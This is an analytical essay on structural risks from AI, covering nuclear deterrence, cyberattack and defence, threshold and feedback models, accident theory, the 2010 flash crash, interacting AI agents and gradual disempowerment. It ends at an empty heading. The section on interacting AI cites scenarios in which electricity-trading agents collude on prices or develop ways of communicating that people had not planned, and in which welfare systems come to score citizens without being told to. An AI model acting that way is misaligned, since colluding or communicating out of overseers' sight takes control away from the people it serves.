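Robert Jervis made this problem, the security dilemma, central to the study of international politics. He writes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so many of the steps one state takes for its own security make others less secure, often unintentionally. Even a state that is certain its neighbour is peaceful today can't be certain about next year. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when states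 can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Systems that track missile launchers make attack easier and are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. In Geist and Lohn's example, the United States would like to be able to find a minor nuclear power's mobile missiles, but Russia and China fear that the same technology could later find theirs.

Two governments can each feel pressure to strike first even if neither wants anything from the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government rates peace at 0 and a war in which its rival strikes first at −100. If both arsenals are secure, striking first spares it very little damage, so it rates that at −95 and would strike only if it thought the rival more than 95% likely to attack. If a first strike could destroy most of the rival's missiles, it might rate striking first at −40, and a 41% chance of an attack would be enough. The rival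 can make the same calculation, and each has more reason to expect an attack because the other has more reason to launch one. Only one of them has to give in to this pressure for war to start, whereas in 1914 several governments had to press on before there was a general war.

A government that fears losing its missiles can also plan to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack, or let commanders in the field decide whether to launch. Either policy makes the missiles harder to destroy on the ground but a false alarm more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that was not happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. A policy of immediate launch gives an officer in his position less time to question the warning.

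Something like this may already have happened in Russia, according to Geist and Lohn. Russia had planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones, but it seems to have changed its mind because of worries about American technology. It began to build the Sarmat, a new silo-based missile that it would probably have to launch while an attack was under way. It also announced a nuclear-powered torpedo that would steer itself across the ocean. Russian planners probably saw the torpedo as a last resort for retaliation, but Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon. AI was only one of the technologies that worried the Russians, so the example is better evidence for the security dilemma than for AI's part in it.

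Making attack easier may not always leave states worse off, however. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace. They do worse as attack gets easier, but beyond some point they start to do better again.

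### How vulnerable are the weapons?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the best-known case that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy, which they summarised in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security, 2017). They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If each shot is independent, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads to be 99% sure of destroying one silo in 1985, but only two by 2017.

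Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos. That may overstate the attacker's chances a little. With two warheads for each silo, the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13%. With three each, or 600 in all, it rises to 82%. The defender may also launch its missiles before the warheads arrive.

Most of this improvement came from better guidance, and AI is only one of the technologies that Lieber and Press list as adding to it. For finding hidden weapons, they describe a trend but give no success rate. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, and the United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. During parts of the Cold War, the United States tracked every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

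Lieber and Press also expect the United States to keep improving these sensors whether or not it wants to threaten anyone's nuclear weapons, because it needs the sensors for conventional war. Private companies are doing some of the work too. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the number of satellites put into orbit each year rose from about 100 in the 2000s to more than 2,800 in 2023, mainly for commercial purposes. A government that promised not to look for launchers would therefore still have much of the capability to find them, and its rivals would have to decide whether to believe the promise.

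*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. In Pimpale's view, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s for whichever country leads in AI. That country could then afford swarms of radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and interceptors in space to shoot down any missiles that survived.

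Making missile defence cheaper than attack would be harder than Pimpale's example suggests. In the example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of the interceptor that stops it from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold one would only make the two costs equal. Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 31% and 51% of their money on making and launching things and the rest on research and administration. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, since an instrument that satellites use to orient themselves can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

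If a breakthrough did come, the defender might be slow to respond. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031 (*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, 2025). It plans to use the class until late in the century.

### Reasons to think hiding will stay easier

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible soon, mainly because the attacker has to find all of the enemy's nuclear forces at once. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the strike fails if it misses even one. The sea blocks radar and distorts sound, underwater drones have limited endurance, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. On land, the defender can put netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker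 also can't rehearse the strike, and Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty.

Specialists have also objected to parts of the case for danger. Thomas MacDonald's MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that tracking launchers by radar from space would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald added that other scholars had underestimated the difficulty because they assumed the launchers' crews would operate them badly. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid grounds for doubting the safety of American submarines.

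The expense is probably the least durable of these obstacles. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and about $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket. But the countermeasures have become no harder to use. Fetter and Sankaran also note that the same cheap satellites could make an arsenal safer, because a large group is harder to destroy than the few that countries now rely on for warnings and communication.

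Horowitz wrote in spring 2026 that the evidence does not yet support a strong empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability, "or even a weak one". He allows that the danger will grow if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. That is a serious qualification, because in a 2017 survey he cites, the average AI researcher expected machines to need about 45 years to do mathematical research by themselves, and they were doing it within ten. But his doubts about tracking submarines depend as much on batteries and the physics of underwater communication, where progress may not keep pace with AI.

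AI may make war more likely before the technology works, because governments act on what they believe it can do. Geist and Lohn based their report partly on three workshops that RAND held in 2017. In one, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts decided that AI could track an enemy's launchers. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed, arguing that learning systems are easy to fool. If experts could not agree, a government in a crisis can hardly be sure. Geist and Lohn think a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. Europeans before 1914 also seem to have overestimated how much new technology would help whoever attacked first.

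Horowitz expects the worst effects soon after militaries adopt a new kind of AI, while they still trust it too much. He also thinks states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI, while a vulnerable state such as North Korea may be more tempted to automate. AI could also help, since a reliable warning system that detected a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think.

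### Break-ins that look like attacks

Zwetsloot and Dafoe fear that AI could worsen what the political scientist Ben Buchanan calls the cybersecurity dilemma, a form of the security dilemma that arises in computer networks. A government that wants to know what a rival's hackers are planning may break into their computers. It has to do this long before any crisis, because getting in and staying in takes time. If the rival discovers the intruder, it can't easily tell whether the purpose is spying or sabotage.

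Cyberattacks are most dangerous when they target the computers that control nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken a country's nuclear command. But he expects these networks to be among the best defended anywhere, and an attacker could not test its software on them without appearing to start a war.

Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders may depend on how much of it both sides use. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In their simple models of land invasions and of attacks on software, extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

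A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find a share p of them. The attacker can use any flaw it has found that the defender has not fixed. If the defender fixes everything it finds, 200 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws remain. If the defender installs only half its fixes in time, 200 × p × (1 − p/2) remain.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if all fixes go in on time | Usable flaws if half do |
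|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 19 |
| 30% | 42 | 51 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 70% | 42 | 91 |
| 90% | 18 | 99 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |

When all the fixes are installed on time, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and then they help the defender. When only half of the fixes are installed on time, better tools never help the defender. A hacker may need only one flaw, whereas a state hunting for launchers must find them all. Even in the defender's best case in the table, with two usable flaws on average, the attacker has an 86% chance of having at least one.

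### Autumn 2026

The eightfold rise in Microsoft's monthly fixes shows that defenders were finding more flaws, but attackers were also busier. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers were using automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said that they were using existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

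This fits the model if both sides are still in the range where more searching favours the attacker, or if defenders are finding enough flaws but installing the fixes too slowly. The second explanation seems closer to what the centre described. A rise in attacks can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show how many failed or how many the defenders' own AI prevented. Adding code to real programs also introduces new flaws, so defenders may never reach the bottom of the table.

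The model also leaves out the risk of installing fixes too quickly. Faster fixes can reduce the number of usable flaws, but a hurried one can bring down the network it was meant to protect, as the director of national intelligence says happened at the NSA. That outage doesn't show whether AI has given attackers a lasting advantage.

The step from computer security to war is still conjecture. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, argues that AI could increase tension between states by strengthening cyberattacks, but concedes that direct links between technological progress and conflict are "tenuous". The NSA's outage suggests one way it could happen, since in a crisis the loss of a classified network might look like the start of an attack. In November officials had time to look for an attacker, but in a crisis they might have much less, because a land-based missile takes about 30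 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States.

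## Why can small changes cause large harms?

A failed patch is usually a nuisance, but during a crisis between nuclear powers it might help start a war. The harm depends less on the patch than on what else is happening when it fails. In a nonlinear system like this, a small cause can do great harm, so someone who looks for a cause as large as the harm may never find one.

### A hundred people and one riot

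The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in a crowd has a threshold, which is the number of people who must already be rioting before they will join in. Suppose that 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts by breaking a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

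If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, and a survey would show hardly any difference between the two crowds. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them.

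The counterfactual test cannot single out one cause of this riot. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are mainly interested in situations where one agent's behaviour makes little difference, but here it makes a large one. If the person with a threshold of 3 had stayed at home, only three people would have rioted, and without the person with a threshold of 50, only 50 would have. The full riot depended on every person in the crowd, so the test identifies all of them as causes. Nobody could have known beforehand whom to keep at home.

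Granovetter chose an unusually fragile crowd, in which each new rioter brings in exactly one more. If everyone's threshold is instead a random number from 0 to 99, all 100 people riot in only about 2.7% of crowds. In about half of them, at most one person riots, either because nobody has a threshold of 0 (37%) or because only one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1 (14%). So a small change can cause a large harm in such a system, but most won't.

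Governments and companies may have thresholds too. Bob Work predicted that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only after its adversaries had gained an advantage from them, which implies a threshold of about one.

### How strong is the loop?

Each person who joins a riot makes it easier for the next, so a riot is a reinforcing loop. How far such a loop goes depends on its gain, g, which is how much of a change comes back after one trip round the loop. If g is less than 1, an initial change of 1 eventually grows to

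1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

| Gain | Total effect of an initial change of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | Grows until something else stops it |

Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 only increases the total from 2 to 2.5. Raising it by about the same amount, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the total ten times as large. Knowing only that a reinforcing loop exists is therefore not very informative.

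*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes a loop that could form when organisations ask language models for advice on policy and strategy. These questions are hard, which is why people want help and also why they can't easily tell when the advice is wrong. When errors go unnoticed, people keep trusting the model and see less need for oversight. Other organisations see the model in use and take this as a recommendation. Pilditch argues that harm which seems to rise steadily with use will accelerate.

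Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on the gain, which is the number of further errors each unnoticed error leads to. If ten unnoticed errors lead to two more, the loop increases the harm by a quarter, but if they lead to nine more, it multiplies the harm by ten. Models were also much weaker in 2024 than they are now. Better models make fewer errors, but people have better reasons to stop checking them, so progress could raise or lower the gain.

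### Perrow and Leveson on accidents

A problem is harder to contain when it spreads faster than people can respond. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called systems with this property tightly coupled. Their steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes if something goes wrong. Perrow also looked at whether a system is complex, meaning that its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators can't see. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom brings down the others.

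His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that the system contained too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. None of the initial faults was serious by itself, and the operators' decision made sense given what they could see.

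Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were bound to happen eventually in such systems, even if rarely. Operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but they must follow a central plan at once and without argument when it is tightly coupled, and an organisation can't easily have both. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

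Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees that a system can fail even when every part works. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Its software probably mistook the jolt of its legs unfolding for a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The sensors and the software both behaved as specified.

Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, which people can prevent. Analysts using the method in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) first identify what must never happen and who or what is supposed to prevent it. They then examine what that controller can do, what it assumes about the state of the system, and what feedback it receives. They also look for actions that would be dangerous if omitted, mistimed or stopped too soon. At Three Mile Island, this analysis would identify the indicator light as a problem, because operators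 needed to know the valve's actual position and the light showed only the signal sent to it.

In 2009, Leveson and three colleagues argued that Perrow was too pessimistic because he thought of safety mainly as adding backups. Engineers can also simplify a system, loosen the links between its parts or remove the hazard altogether, so complexity and tight coupling are partly choices. Perrow might have accepted this and still expected accidents. He emphasised that slack costs money, and that the people who decide how much to buy are often not the ones who get hurt.

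Both positions are hard to test. If a power station runs for 40 years without a normal accident, Perrow can say it has been lucky, and after almost any accident, a follower of Leveson can find some constraint that nobody enforced. Leveson's approach is more useful to someone who has to run the power station, but it is harder to apply where nobody designed the whole system. For example, AI has shortened the time in which a company can safely test a software patch, which has tightened the coupling between companies and attackers. Leveson's analysis extends to managers, regulators and legislatures, so it could identify that problem, but no existing controller sets the pace for all the companies and attackers.

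Standard risk calculations also account poorly for interactions. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) reviewed the usual methods, which list possible accidents with a likelihood and a consequence for each, and found none with a term for how well people, machines and organisations work together. Their example is a port that refuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Adding software to monitor the AI reduces the calculated risk, but the calculation can easily leave out whether anyone has trained the operators.

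Flehmig and colleagues propose a further term between 0 and 2, with values above 1 for a badly matched system. They suggest what to measure, such as operators' competence and the organisation's safety culture, but do not say how to combine the measurements. If the term is an ordinary multiplier, it can at most double the risk. That seems too little to explain their example of nonlinearity, in which a minor sensor glitch and an operator's slight doubt together cause a critical warning to be ignored.

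### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The programs involved were simple by today's standards, but this "flash crash" is one of the best-documented cases of automated systems affecting one another, because regulators had records of every trade.

Kilian cites the crash as a reminder that "isolated system failures can spread quickly". It is not obvious which system failed. Investigators have blamed a badly designed selling program, which would make the crash something like an accident. They have also blamed a trader's fake orders, which would make it misuse. Others have blamed the market itself.

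Much of the action took place in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each was worth about $50,000.

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | A trader in London, Navinder Singh Sarao, cancels a set of large fake sell orders |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have fallen below 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
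| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission released their staff's findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). The staff gave a central role to the mutual fund's selling program, which aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it ended up selling.

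Volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If fast traders buy the fund's contracts and pass them to one another, volume rises even without any lasting buyers, and the program sells faster. In a simplified version of this loop, if each contract the program sells changes hands 11 times within a minute, including the first sale, it leads the program to sell another 0.99 contracts in the next minute. If each contract changes hands 12 times, the program sells another 1.08, so the gain is above 1 and sales would keep accelerating if nothing else changed.

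The program did what the fund had told it to do, so the accident came from its design. According to the official findings, the fund had sold as many contracts in one day within the previous year, but it had used several methods, some of which took account of price, and the sale had taken more than five hours. This is good evidence that a better program would have made a crash less likely. However, the market data company Nanex disputed the program's part in the crash, arguing that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately. Other researchers found that half of its orders were of that kind.

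Sarao's part became public only in April 2015, when British police arrested him at the request of the United States. He had adapted an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large fake sell orders at a time, just far enough from the current price that nobody was likely to accept them. Other traders saw the orders and thought many people wanted to sell. This practice, called spoofing, let him profit from the price movements that followed.

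According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash. It changed its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded as a result. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all visible offers to sell. Sarao agreed in a November 2016 settlement to pay about $38.6 million, and he also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that, because he had helped the government identify other cheats, a judge sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in jail.

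Sarao was clearly guilty, but it is unclear how much he contributed to the crash. According to the court order, his actions contributed to an imbalance between buyers and sellers. The order also found that this imbalance contributed to a sudden shortage of buyers, which contributed to the crash "in conjunction with other market events". Sarao accepted this wording in a settlement, where he had little reason to dispute the economics. He had also withdrawn his fake orders about five minutes before prices reached their lowest point, although they may already have driven buyers away.

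The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao had used the program on over 400 trading days. Fortune's *Soon to be extradited flash crash trader faces 350 years in jail* (2016) reports that the British judge who approved his extradition doubted the role that prosecutors gave him in the crash, noting that the crash happened on only one of those days. Spoofing on that scale therefore did not normally cause a crash, but this crash might still not have happened without it.

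In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts, to find out what had happened to the intermediaries. Intermediaries buy from people in a hurry to sell, then resell soon afterwards. The researchers classed the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

Together, these intermediaries never held more than about 6,000 contracts on the day of the crash or the days before, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. During the fall, longer-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Other traders bought most of this excess, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time to offset their purchases, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

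The high-frequency traders did not noticeably change how they reacted to prices when the crash began. Even on ordinary days, they tended to trade in the direction the price was moving, buying up the last contracts at the old price just before it rose. Shortly before the trading pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell sharply. Their usual trading had seemed to protect sellers from sharp price falls because it had not been tested by such heavy selling. The E-mini market also did not require them, or anyone else, to keep buying.

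These data are an excellent record of who traded with whom, but they don't include orders that never led to a trade, so they can't show what effect Sarao's fake orders had. Kirilenko and colleagues also don't conclude whether the fast traders' activity caused the price changes or merely accompanied them. Their paper is not an independent check on the official account, because that account used an early version of it.

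The explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. The fund's program explains why so much selling came at once and continued as the price fell. The intermediaries' limited capacity explains why the price had to fall so far to attract buyers, and the links between markets explain why shares fell too. Sarao's orders may explain some of the earlier shortage of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, reached much the same conclusion before Sarao's orders were publicly known. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and that bad economic news from Europe had kept traders nervous all day.

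Unlike in the cases that Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress, one agent, the fund, could probably have prevented this crash by selling more slowly. But the market would have remained just as vulnerable to the next large seller. US government bond prices also swung suddenly on 15 October 2014, and Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may have become part of normal trading.

### When AI systems react to one another

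Part of what went wrong in 2010 was that the programs reacted very quickly to one another's trades. AI systems that act on people's behalf could react to one another in the same way in other parts of life. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines where this might happen. It defines systemic risk as harm to a large part of society, and concentrates on harm that arises from how AI systems interact and that no one could predict from studying each system alone. In one scenario, AI agents trade power on an electricity grid. They might all buy or sell at once, keep prices high without an agreement, or develop ways of communicating that people had not planned. In another, AI systems that handle welfare payments gradually come to score citizens, although nobody has told them to.

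The danger of everyone reacting at once is easy to reproduce with a little arithmetic. Suppose that the grid is short of 10 megawatts (MW) and the price of power goes up. Software in each home responds by using 50 watts less for every megawatt of shortage, and by using 50 watts more for every megawatt of surplus. All the homes respond at the same moment, and none allows for what the others are doing. (The numbers are invented.)

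| Homes with the software | At first | After one response | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW short | 5 short | 2.5 short | 1.25 short |
| 20,000 | 10 MW short | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| 30,000 | 10 MW short | 5 over | 2.5 short | 1.25 over |
| 50,000 | 10 MW short | 15 over | 22.5 short | 33.75 over |

The software in each home is the same in every row, and it always does something sensible. The first 20,000 homes make the grid steadier. Beyond 40,000, each response is bigger than the shortage or surplus it was meant to correct, and the swings grow until the homes run out of appliances to switch on or off. A trial with 10,000 homes would not have revealed the problem. A balancing loop like this becomes destructive if it is too strong and too many people act on the same outdated information.

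Many agents that rely on the same system can also fail together without reacting to one another. Suppose that 100 banks each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more banks make it on the same day is about one in 13 million. If they all use one AI model that has a 1% chance of making the mistake, all of them will make it about once every 100 days. The average number of mistakes is one a day in both cases. The shared model is worse if the financial system can cope with a few mistakes at a time but not with 100. But it might be better if the company behind the model can correct the mistake everywhere at once.

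The scenarios in Darius and colleagues help identify what might go wrong, but they are not evidence of how often it will. The pricing experiments are stronger evidence because researchers watched the programs interact. Lee's mixed markets suggest that a group's behaviour can be hard to infer from how its members behave, so a company that tests its own model carefully, but without other models present, could easily miss a problem.

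### Can anyone measure structural risk?

Kilian has made one of the fuller attempts to turn these ideas into a method. He begins with three categories of structural risk:

- **Antecedent structural causes**, where conditions in society make AI more dangerous. Competition may lead a company to release a model before testing it properly, or the custom of sharing software openly may spread an unsafe one.
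- **Antecedent AI system causes**, where AI changes society. Kilian's examples include recommendation algorithms that push people towards extreme opinions, and sensors that make nuclear weapons easier to find.
- **Deleterious feedback loops**, where each influence strengthens the other. In one of his examples, distrust led the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and this sped up China's efforts to make its own.

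The first two categories correspond roughly to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. Kilian concedes that sorting risks this way is something of "a chicken-and-egg problem", since almost every case leads to further effects in both directions. The second category is also so wide that it includes using AI to design a biological weapon, which most people would call misuse.

Kilian sees three drivers behind all three categories: trust, power and incentives. Each can operate at any level from a single person to the whole world, so an analyst can look for problems at each combination of driver and level. But two analysts may classify the same problem differently. For example, when market pressure leads a company to bypass safety standards, Kilian classifies the problem under trust, although it looks like a clear case of incentives.

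He then connects the drivers in a causal loop diagram. An arrow with a plus sign means that more of one thing leads to more of another, and an arrow with a minus sign means that more of one leads to less of the other. For example, the arrow from disinformation to trust has a minus sign because disinformation reduces trust. If lower trust leads governments to put out more propaganda of their own, that arrow also has a minus sign, because less of one thing leads to more of the other. If the propaganda then adds to the disinformation, the last arrow has a plus sign. The two minuses cancel out, so the loop is reinforcing, as is any loop with an even number of minus signs.

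A diagram like this is a good way to find loops that people in separate departments might overlook. But it has the same arrows and signs whether a loop's gain is 0.2 or 1.1. At 0.2, a burst of disinformation grows by a quarter and stops, while at 1.1 it keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. A policymaker with a limited budget needs to know which kind each loop is, so someone has to measure the gains.

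Kilian accepts that measurement will be imprecise and proposes an index as a start. It has four parts:

| Part of the index | What it would track |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | How fast AI improves and how widely it spreads |
| Integration | How far businesses and armed forces build it into their work |
| Policy | Whether governments and companies adopt good rules or abandon them |
| Dependence | How much people and organisations rely on AI to make decisions and do their work |

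Analysts would convert each measure to a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and combine the results into a score for a country or the world. Much of the data already exists, for instance at the OECD and in Stanford University's AI Index. Experts would have to judge the rest, including which policies count as good.

Kilian has not calculated the index, so there are no scores to compare with later events. He compares it to the political risk indices that governments and companies already use, but those can be checked against a record of coups and defaults. A first test would be to calculate the index for past years and see whether it rose before the kinds of trouble it is supposed to warn of.

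Thresholds add to the problems of any index that averages. In Granovetter's two crowds, the average threshold differs by only 0.01, but the number of rioters differs by 99. Likewise, an index of AI's spread through homes would rise smoothly as the number of homes grew from 10,000 to 50,000, even though the grid would become unstable somewhere in between. To notice the instability, an analyst would need to know how the homes interact and how much the grid can absorb.

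Kilian also proposes simulation, which could help here. In an agent-based model, researchers set rules for each simulated person, company or state, let them interact, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Kilian would use the index to set the starting conditions and then have officials play through some of the results as war games. He has not run these simulations either, and he warns that a model with too many agents and details stops being useful.

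Granovetter's crowd is a very small agent-based model, and it gives some idea of what to expect from larger ones. With random thresholds, it can show that most crowds stay peaceful and a few erupt completely. To predict what a particular crowd will do, someone would have to ask its members for their thresholds, meaning how many others would have to riot before they joined. A company or government that knows how many rivals would have to cut corners before it did the same has good reasons to keep that number secret.

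## Could people lose control of society without any AI seizing it?

The most far-reaching claim about structural risk is that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, even if no AI system ever tried to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this "gradual disempowerment". They first set it out in January 2025 in a longer paper called *Gradual Disempowerment*, in six steps:

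1. People live within large systems, such as economies and states, that they influence and that at present serve them fairly well. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems in line with what people want. One is deliberate choice, as when people vote or decide what to buy. The other is that the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
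4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI can pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to secure even food and shelter.

According to this argument, people could lose control even if nobody is malicious and each AI system does roughly what its owner asks, because competition pushes organizations to replace people with machines. A company that keeps people in jobs that machines do better loses business to one that doesn't, and Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure among governments and in culture.

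### Three systems that need people

Companies need people as workers and customers. They pay people wages, and compete to make what people want to spend those wages on. If AI takes over most jobs, and later the decisions about what to build and where to invest, people will receive a smaller share of income and companies will have less reason to cater to them. Companies could still do very well by selling to one another.

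Culture has depended on people even more completely. Until recently, only people could create and spread songs, rumours and religions. A custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would tend to die out with them. AI systems can now produce and spread culture too, and they are not harmed by customs that ruin people. They can also learn what a particular person finds hard to resist.

A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and its soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government that got its taxes from AI companies and replaced its officials and police with software would have less to fear from its citizens and less to gain from keeping them healthy and educated. Even if it ran efficiently, they might have no way to change its course.

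People usually deal with trouble in one of these systems by turning to another. The fifth step is worrying because drift could weaken the remedies too:

| What goes wrong | Where people usually turn | What could weaken the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stop serving people | Government, to tax and regulate them | The government depends on the companies for its revenue |
| Government stops listening | Strikes, protests and the press | Employers don't need the strikers, and AI writes most of the news |
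| Media become manipulative | New rules, or paying for something better | The media's owners influence the rules, and people have less to spend |

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The argument depends mostly on its second step, especially the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need people's work. If institutions do so mainly because people vote, own property and care about one another, then machines taking over the work might not change very much. Kulveit and colleagues think people can easily underrate the importance of this need because nobody has ever seen a society without it, but that also means nobody can test the claim directly.

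Oil-producing countries offer a partial comparison, since a government funded by oil needs its people's work less. Several such governments have never allowed a free election. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests a country with strong institutions can keep them after its government gains another source of revenue, although even Norway still needs teachers, soldiers and rig workers.

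Workers have influence when they can withhold work that someone else needs. Slavery shows that being needed is not enough to give people influence. Plantation owners in the American South depended entirely on the people they enslaved, but this gave those people no vote and no wages, because law and violence kept them from refusing to work. Automation would remove workers' influence without force, because they could still refuse to work but nobody would need their work.

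Pensioners are a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues. Hardly any employer needs them, yet in rich countries they receive a large part of public spending and politicians court them. This may be because they vote under rules that working people won, and have working children who would object if the state let them starve. Even so, their influence shows that people can keep influence for decades after their work is no longer needed. The need for people's work therefore seems to be an important source of influence, as the second step claims, but it is much less clear that the other sources would fail without it.

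People could live well without wages if everyone held shares in the companies that ran the machines, or if the state taxed those companies and shared out the money. Some economists would see this as an answer to the whole problem. It would deal with poverty, but shares and tax laws are worth something only while a government enforces them, so people would then depend heavily on a government that had little need of them.

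### Must the AI disobey anyone?

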